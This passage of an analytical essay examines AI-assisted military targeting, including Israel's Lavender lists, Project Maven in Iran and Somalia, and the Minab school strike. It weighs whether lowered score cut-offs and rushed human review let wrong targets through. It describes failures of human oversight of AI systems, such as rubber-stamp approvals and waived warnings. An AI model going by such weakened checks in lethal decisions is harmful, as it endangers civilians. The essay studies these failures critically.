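There is plenty of evidence of the demand for more targets. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that the air force used up much of its vetted target list within days, and five said that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical essay, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, he asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

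Even a limit on the risk to civilians could add to the pressure for more targets. On 8 October the high command allowed strikes that together endangered up to 500 civilians a day. Officials called this a cap, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. The army removed the limit two days later.

Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender to the Times as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the military's own description. Six officers added that the databases were sometimes out of date, so a man who had left Hamas could still be listed. Most of the witnesses in both investigations are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any of Abraham's original six.

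### The 2026 film

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary with testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers. The title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. The directors write in Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026) that they recorded the interviews over three years and had already published some of the testimony in +972 Magazine and The Guardian, so the film is not independent confirmation of the 2024 investigation.

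The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* gives new figures from an interviewee, who says that Lavender had a 15% margin of error and identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members. That would mean 9,000 to 10,500 wrong numbers, compared with 3,700 wrong people on a list of 37,000 with a 10% error rate. A lower cut-off would produce a longer list with a higher error rate. But one person can have several phones, and the newspaper doesn't date the larger figure, so the two lists can't be treated as measurements from before and after a change in the cut-off.

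The newspaper also found that the English subtitles were sometimes stronger than what the speakers said. One man said there was an approval of "like, 500 for a single person", which the subtitles turned into an approval to kill 500 for one human target. B.'s sentence also calls for caution, because its meaning depends partly on words that the magazine put in brackets. Abraham defends the film's checking in The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), saying that the film-makers verified the speakers' identities and the cases they discussed, and that Guardian editors had access to the raw material.

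*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces the seven-point rebuttal that the military published. In it, the military says that AI has never "independently selected" targets and that Lavender only assists analysts. The first statement is consistent with B.'s account, in which a person approved every name, if only for 20 seconds. None of the seven points addresses whether the rating needed for a strike ever changed.

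A critic in The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that the key question is whether the claims about final decisions come from people who took part in them. The Guardian, which produced the film, has replied that its witnesses include people involved in final authorisation. A critic in TheWrap's *‘NAZA’ Claims About IDF Action in Gaza Deserve a Closer Look* objects that Abraham's 2024 investigation never established how many of the 37,000 people marked were killed by the army. This objection is fair, and it limits any estimate of the harm. Even if someone proved that the cut-off fell, the number of people wrongly marked would not show how many were wrongly killed.

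### Why the death toll cannot isolate the cut-off

Israeli military intelligence keeps a database of people it considers active members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's 2025 joint investigation, *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, reports that the database contained 47,653 names in May of that year. The army listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. Gaza's Health Ministry put the total number of dead at 53,000 at the time. If all the other dead were civilians, civilians made up 83% of the total.

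Both counts behind the 83% figure are uncertain. The database leaves out fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. These omissions would make 83% too high. The ministry's toll probably misses many dead, which could make the percentage too low. The military did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but later called them incorrect without explaining why. Senior Israeli officers estimate that two to three civilians have died for every militant, which would make civilians 67% to 75% of the dead.

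The older military counts are less reliable because, until the army had this database, they relied largely on commanders reporting how many "terrorists" their troops had killed. An intelligence source who accompanied the troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death", much as happened under the Phoenix Program in Vietnam. Three sources said that Unit 8200's commander also circulated a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed. This gave staff a reason to want the number to rise.

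The length of Lavender's list alone can't show how many of the names were wrong. At its reported peak the list had 37,000 names, more than the 25,000 to 30,000 people in Hamas's military wing by American and Israeli estimates before the war. But Lavender also marked members of Islamic Jihad. The later database, with 47,653 names, also weakens the argument that Lavender's list was too long to be accurate.

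Nor can the civilian share of the dead. Suppose every strike aims at one person and kills him along with k bystanders, all of them civilians. If p is the chance that the target really is a militant, then

civilian share of the dead = (k + 1 − p) / (k + 1)

Very different combinations give the same result:

| Chance that the target is a militant | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian share of the dead |
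|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 83% |
| 75% | 3.5 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 83% |

The ratio in the Israeli database could therefore come from a force that never misidentified anyone or from one that misidentified half its targets. The cut-off also has fairly little effect on the ratio when many bystanders die. With five bystanders killed per strike, a fall in precision from 90% to 60% raises the civilian share of deaths only from 85% to 90%. At 90% precision, reducing the number of bystanders killed per strike from five to two lowers the share from 85% to 70%.

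Two Israeli strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, show how much the other settings matter. According to Kingsley, when Israel struck his home in 2014, it first phoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile, and everybody escaped, including him. Israel gave no warning on 10 October 2023, when a fighter jet hit the building he was visiting with what the newspaper assessed was a one-ton bomb, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. He was a real member both times, so an identity cut-off cannot explain the difference between the strikes.

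Three days before that second strike, the high command had let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians per strike, made warning shots optional and extended targeting to the lowest-ranking fighters. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90% of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks. The army also preferred to strike junior militants at home, and officers told +972 Magazine that it did so with unguided bombs that brought down the whole house. The military disputes that it ever had fixed allowances for civilian harm. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), it accepts that commanders worked with numerical thresholds, but says these determined how senior the approving officer had to be.

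Some civilians died in strikes that missed a correctly identified target. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. Other strikes did not involve a score for a person. One, aimed at a tunnel on the edge of Gaza City, hit a house where 52 people were sheltering, and two brothers who survived count at least 42 dead. The total death toll also includes people killed by ground troops.

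Comparing the weeks before and after the cut-off moved would not isolate the effect of that change, even if the date were public. The army loosened the collateral limit and the corroboration rule at the start of the war, approved Lavender's lists about two weeks later, and tightened the collateral limit on 5 November. B. says the limit for junior militants had also fallen from 15 to five and risen again before then. Meanwhile many residents were leaving their homes and others were crowding together, which changed how many people a given bomb would kill.

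If the army kept Lavender's ratings and the dates of each change, it could run a better test than one based on the death toll by comparing people rated just above and just below the old cut-off with the 47,653 names. Intelligence sources say those names came from the armed groups' own documents. The comparison would give a rough estimate of precision among the added cases, though some fighters may not appear in the documents. According to the Post, being named in Hamas files could also raise a person's Lavender score, so only documents the army captured after calculating a rating would provide an independent check on it.

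## What fast American campaigns show and do not show

American forces have struck targets about as fast as Israel did in Gaza, also using software, but nobody has publicly described them lowering a score cut-off. Their record therefore helps show what can be inferred from a fast pace alone. A fast pace is evidence of a lower cut-off only to the extent that a lower cut-off makes it more likely. A force can also speed up because it prepared a long list of targets in peacetime, or because software reads material that analysts never had time to open.

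### What Maven detects and what it ranks

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which displays the software's detections alongside satellite images, radar, intercepts and other intelligence. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson.

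One of Maven's jobs is to detect objects in images. A computer-vision model typically marks a possible vehicle or person and attaches a confidence score, and somebody sets the cut-off that the score must meet for the mark to appear on screen. The Pentagon has not published Maven's cut-offs, and Kraus notes that the project has for years been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests.

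Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by strategic importance. The ranking reflects how much a site would matter if it were military, not how likely it is to be military. Moving down the list resembles lowering the minimum rank for a strike in Gaza, because it adds less valuable targets whose identity may be just as certain.

According to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Kraus reports that the US Army corps that used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022 passed along 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest.

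The higher capacity doesn't show that the standard of evidence fell. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026), Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command until 2019, says his staff had too few analysts and left much of their information unread. Some of the new targets may therefore come from evidence that would previously have gone unread. But a shortage of staff to process more cases was also one restraint on lowering the cut-off, and the extra capacity weakens it. Manson also thinks the speed is eroding the ability to cross-check, and describes a targeter who repeatedly clicked "accept".

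### The pace in Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Accounts differ on how many of these came from the Maven software. Military Times writes that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts Maven's suggestions at roughly 1,000. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn court declaration, which Schogol quotes, that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours.

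If both figures count the same kind of strike, the pace fell from about 1,000 on the first day to an average of about 330 a day over the next three. They may count different things, because a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder gives over 3,000 targets for the first days. A falling pace would be consistent with a force working through a prepared list without lowering its standard, but also with one that had already destroyed the targets it most wanted to hit.

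*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. If the list held 10,000 properly checked sites, a force striking 1,000 new ones a day would take ten days to exhaust it, so the first day's total is very weak evidence about the cut-off. The pace of strikes after the list runs out is much stronger evidence, which is why it matters that Israel's target bank in Gaza ran out early.

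*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Without knowing how many targets were on the original list and how many new sites analysts verified during the war, readers can't tell from that total whether the standard for selecting targets fell.

### Published accuracy figures

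The figures below come from Military Times, Kraus and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which relays material from Manson's book.

| Software and date | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models, from 2017 | Under 30% accurate, at times under 10% | New terrain, uncertain conditions |
| Maven in Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Drone video |
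| Experimental Air Force targeting software, 2021 | About 25% accurate, while its own confidence was 90% | Real conditions |
| Maven, data published in 2024 | About 60% accurate, against 84% for human analysts | Overall |
| Maven, data published in 2024 | Under 30% accurate | Bad weather or poor visibility |

The 2024 figures, which Military Times was still citing in March 2026, may not reflect the models used during the Iran war. "Accuracy" also seems to mean different things in different rows. Correctly identifying 60% of objects sounds like recall, while detections that are wrong more than half the time describe precision. Both depend on the cut-off, so percentages from different years can't show whether the cut-off changed unless each is reported with the cut-off used to measure it.

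The Air Force result shows that the system's confidence scores were poorly calibrated. If staff had set a cut-off of 90% and most detections had scored about that, roughly three wrong detections would have passed for every right one, even though the cut-off looked strict.

Even a correct detection can lead to a mistaken strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the testimony of a survivor, Barakat, who said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the strike was a mistake, but a test of detection accuracy would still count the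 case as a success because the software correctly detected a vehicle.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) compiled the names of the dead. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) gives Iranian state media's figures. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) gives figures from Amnesty International.

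| Source of the toll | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 students |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier total of 168 dead, so state media may have reported that total as the number of children. Airwars' assessment also gives a lower minimum of 152, which excludes victims Airwars could not confirm independently of the prosecutor.

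The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2016 show the school fenced off from the compound, with its own entrance, but the American target database still listed the site as a Guard facility ten years later. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that had no link to the database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

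Staff had other chances to catch the error. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting, says that the targeting system contained warnings about old records, and that a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it went on the strike list. Three anonymous sources told CNN that commanders approved such sites despite the warnings, and two said the reason was speed. Analysts had first updated the records of mobile targets and of the sites most dangerous to American forces, and left fixed sites until later.

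American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting these targets. A CNN report carried by KEYT describes the initial review, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had been asked to join, as "more surface-level".

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which more than two dozen current and former officials, speaking anonymously, blamed the strike on a compressed timetable, old intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection teams and too much reliance on AI. The school was mislabelled when it was entered into Maven, which then recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff had expected the software to flag outdated information. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data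 and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

None of these accounts mentions a changed score cut-off, and a stricter one would probably not have helped. A system that ranks sites by importance assumes the label "Guard facility" is correct, so the ranking cannot correct it. Suppose that 0.5% of the military sites on a list turn to civilian use each year. After ten years without updates, about 49 of every 1,000 records will be wrong. Raising the cut-off removes few of those errors if the score relies on the same outdated records.

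The waived warnings are closer to a lowered standard. A rule that staff must recheck old records before a strike is part of the effective cut-off, so a commander who waives it accepts weaker evidence. A comparison with earlier practice is missing. If commanders had always waived most of these warnings, the standard was already low and did not fall because of the war. If they had usually ordered a recheck, demand for targets lowered the effective cut-off at Minab without anyone changing a score.

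NDTV reports that a UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars published an analysis of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the analysis's main figures, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

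| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, an increase of about six percentage points with a standard error of about five, so chance alone could produce a rise that large.

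The rules changed at almost the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the stricter Obama-era requirements, including near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab had previously been targets only if they threatened the United States. Under the new directive, commanders could strike anyone they deemed a member, and they consulted the intelligence agencies less. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. None of these changes involved software, but they widened the definition of a target and reduced the certainty required.

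The timing of the strikes also suggests that Maven was not the main cause. According to an AFP report on Amnesty's research, carried by SpaceWar, strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before the software arrived, and American forces carried out 34 between then and the end of the year. If Amnesty's count is comparable with Airwars', more than half of the 64 strikes counted as "before" Maven took place under the looser rules. The annual rate would then have been about 24 before the rules changed, 45 between the change and Maven's arrival, and 76 afterwards.

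Maven's arrival also did not mean that anyone was using it. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the analysis on Airwars' own site, Shabibi says that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm in Somalia. That is a fair answer to claims that Maven made strikes safer, but the same gaps in the data prevent anyone from showing that it made them more dangerous.

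### The case that software reduces error

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were concerned that targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Supporters of the software draw the opposite lesson from Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error, because it can compare old and new satellite images and search public sources, and even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. Some targeting experts want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps. Palantir has reportedly since changed its software to recheck the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Maven played no part in the American strike that killed ten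 civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal, but Kraus quotes a Maven team member who believes that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved them.

Most of these proposals use software to remove targets from the list. A tool that can only remove targets cannot lower the cut-off, so the case for it is good if it works and staff do not relax their own checks. Maven also finds and prioritises targets, and with such a tool a lower error rate may not mean fewer errors. If software halves the share of strikes that are wrong while the force triples the number of strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

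A newer test suggests that satellite images alone would be a weak safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the testing company Vals gave several AI models public photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. The photographs showed a wall separating the school from the compound. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. Vals did not test Maven, and finding targets is a different task from checking whether a listed target is a school. A text search for the school's name might have done better than any reading of the photographs.

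### Records that would settle it

An investigator would need the confidence cut-off of each Maven detection model by date, region and software version to see whether anyone lowered it before or during a campaign. For ranked lists, the investigator would need to know the lowest-ranked target struck each day and whether targets were ranked by importance or probability.

For Iran, the database should show when somebody last verified each site, which sites carried warnings, who waived those warnings and which targets went to optional vetting. Comparing the share of warnings waived in the last days of February 2026 with that in ordinary months would show whether the demand for targets had changed the standard. For Somalia, a list of the strikes that used Maven would let researchers compare them with other strikes in the same area under the same rules.

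The Pentagon's Minab investigation probably contains the records for at least that site. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings more than 120 days after the strike, and lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, the Pentagon had still not published the investigation, although officials told Bloomberg it had been effectively complete for several months.

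## Whether human review catches the added errors

The main defence of a low cut-off is that a person checks every name before anyone acts on it. How well this works depends on the share of wrong names that reviewers reject. In the invented population, a cut-off of 2.5 marks 15,000 members and 6,210 non-members. Suppose reviewers reject 30% of the wrong names and 5% of the right ones.

| List | Members | Non-members | Precision |
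|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, no review | 15,000 | 6,210 | 71% |
| 2.5, reviewers reject 30% of non-members | 14,250 | 4,347 | 77% |
| 2.5, reviewers reject two thirds of non-members | 14,250 | 2,070 | 87% |
| 3.0, no review | 9,256 | 1,350 | 87% |
| 3.0, reviewers reject 30% of non-members | 8,793 | 945 | 90% |

Reviewers would have to reject about two thirds of the wrong names to restore the stricter list's 87% precision. Even then, 2,070 non-members would remain because the list is longer. To reduce that number to 1,350, reviewers would have to reject 78% of the wrong names. The comparison also makes the lower cut-off look better than it is, since the same reviewers could have checked the shorter list and raised its precision to 90%.

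An investigator can estimate the minimum number of wrong names that passed review from the reviewers' rejection rate and the error rate in a random sample taken before review. The reviewers who catch 30% of the wrong names reject 12% of all names. If the sample shows that 29% of the names are wrong, then at least 17 in every 100 names were wrong and passed review, even if every rejection was correct.

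### Less time for each name

Lowering the cut-off also leaves reviewers less time for each name. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the review of AI output, expresses the limit as an inequality: the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Beyond that limit, reviewers either skip some cases or review all of them less thoroughly, and they catch a smaller share of the errors.

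Suppose the reviewers have a total of 5,000 minutes a day, about ten people's working day, and 250 new names a day score above 3.0. The shares of errors caught in this table are guesses, which fall as the time available for each name falls.

| Cut-off | Names per day | Minutes per name | Wrong names | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 250 | 20 | 32 | 60% | 19 | 13 |
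| 2.5 | 500 | 10 | 146 | 30% | 44 | 102 |
| 2.0 | 1,025 | 5 | 536 | 15% | 80 | 456 |

As the cut-off falls from 3.0 to 2.0, reviewers catch four times as many errors a day, but the number they miss rises from 13 to 456. A report that counted only the errors caught would make review appear to be working better. *Flow-by-Flow* warns of this problem, because institutions respond to the errors they observe.

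The best real-world evidence on how time per case affects review comes from the US patent office, where examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions and found that they then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the data covered 1.4 million applications, and examiners at pay grade 14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

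Patent examiners must find grounds to refuse an application, so they are more likely to grant it when they are short of time. Target reviewers face the same pressure if they can approve a name with one click but must write out a reason for rejecting it.

### Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

People can accept a machine's advice too readily (automation bias) or reject it too readily (algorithm aversion), and either error can kill civilians. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

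That example comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets from the US Army academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their own. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. For only the rounds where the advice was wrong, a statistical model estimates the rates at 8% and 18%.

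The study's figures for how often people rejected correct advice, 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are probably too high. If accurate, they would make algorithm aversion much the bigger problem. According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, and to count keeping the right answer as rejecting advice.

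The same problem would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, because people can't switch to an answer they have already given. It probably doesn't explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. The cadets scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, so wrong advice should have contradicted the cadets' answers more often, giving them more chances to switch.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for one still in testing). The public hardly made this distinction. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but even a careful analyst who does so may accept the added errors if the system was tested before the cut-off changed.

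People deferred far more often in two experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

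| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants took the task seriously, and were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Those who kept their answers had been more confident initially. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although nobody had told them whether its earlier answers were right.

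The two studies probably differ largely because of what people could check. The cadets had a guide to three visible features that settled the easier cases. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of an image shown for two thirds of a second, and the researchers caution that the task does not resemble real military procedures. An analyst who has three minutes and cannot read the suspect's language, like the one in Airwars' fictional kill chain, is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

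Expertise seems to help too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Of the nine that found bias, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. This is a reason to expect trained intelligence analysts to do better than the volunteers in most experiments, provided the analysts are doing work they were trained for.

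### Working against the clock

Experiments with time limits show that people rely more on a machine when hurried, but don't clearly show that they accept more of its errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round they had only ten seconds for half the images. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

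The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side with the AI's help. The 7% rate was the same with and without the time limit, but the experts' average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points with the limit. That comparison is based on only 19 cases in each condition. There is stronger evidence that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when hurried, and that more experienced experts gave it less.

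In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. A simulated face recognition system then gave its answer, which participants knew would be right 92.3% of the time. With its help, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still below the 92.3% they would have reached by always agreeing with it.

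When the system was wrong, its advice reduced people's accuracy by 44% relative to their unaided accuracy with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. The differences between time limits could be due to chance because the system made only two errors per limit. People who said they were guessing switched to its wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% of those who felt certain. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) likewise found only a marginal increase in overreliance under time pressure when people answered before seeing the advice.

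Haste can also make people overlook real threats. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, and most of the loss came from missed items rather than false alarms. If target analysts made the same kind of mistake, they would reject more real members. But the software has already shown them the incriminating evidence, so in a hurry they are more likely to overlook evidence that the person is a civilian.

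### Whether the added errors are easier to spot

People added by a lower cut-off resemble known targets less closely, so mistakes among them should be easier to recognise. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, tested this with 801 untrained volunteers. Each judged 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar enough to match at one of three levels of strictness. The volunteers caught some of these errors at every level, but fewer at stricter levels, where the pairs looked most alike. How many they caught also depended on which of four algorithms had produced the errors, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate.

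This is good evidence for review, but the volunteers had no time limit and did not know what the algorithm had decided, so they could not defer to it. They could also see the faces, whereas someone reviewing a score derived from phone records may have only those records to look at.

Errors also become more common as the cut-off falls, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, and professionals shifted about as much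 as novices. The true effect is probably smaller than the average across these studies, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

Civilians are the rare item on a target list. They make up about 13% of the names at a cut-off of 3.0 and 29% at 2.5, so reviewers should become more willing to reject names as the cut-off falls. But the shift in these experiments was larger when people learned after each answer whether it was right, and analysts seldom learn whether they were right to approve someone.

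Without such feedback, reviewers may even become more lenient. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people who received no feedback broadened their definition of a category as examples of it became rarer. An analyst working down a list could similarly start to count weaker cases as members as real members become scarcer.

In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets when targets were rare, but they did not make more false alarms when targets were frequent. A list made up mostly of real members may therefore not lead reviewers to approve more non-members, though people made so few false alarms in those experiments that a small effect could have gone unnoticed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If that is right, shorter shifts might help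 more than feedback.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

Accounts of military practice are much less detailed than the laboratory evidence. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the Maven software at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little indication of why the software had flagged them. Nobody has published how many of those targets were wrong or whether anyone checked them later. If nearly all were right, his trust was reasonable, but a log of his clicks would not show whether he had examined the targets before accepting them.

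His change of mind fits earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system works well at a strict cut-off, its reviewers may therefore be least watchful just before somebody lowers the cut-off.

In a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working twelve hours a day without a break, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar's company sells the software, and other people may also have checked the targets. Five minutes is still much longer than the 20-second review that one Israeli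 officer described.

People and software notice different things. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that experienced drone-video screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, which early Maven models could not. She also says that screeners who watched video all day missed a lot, and that Maven began to pick up people they had not seen. Human review can therefore help if the reviewer looks at the video and not just the software's label.

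### What makes a check independent

To catch the software's errors, a reviewer needs evidence the software has not used. *Who is controlling whom?* describes a security system that calculates where to bring down a drone carrying a bomb. An operator can veto the chosen crash site and pick another, but the same system supplies the acceptable sites. If the system's population data are wrong, the veto does not help much.

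A low cut-off can be defensible if reviewers check names against separate evidence. The second source in the earlier example confirms 90% of members but only 10% of non-members. If reviewers of the list at 2.5 approved only the names it confirmed, they would pass 13,500 members and 621 non-members, a precision of 96%. That is more members and fewer civilians than on the unreviewed list at 3.0. The calculation fails if the second source is not independent, for example if it is an informant repeating what an intercept suggested or a database copied from the first.

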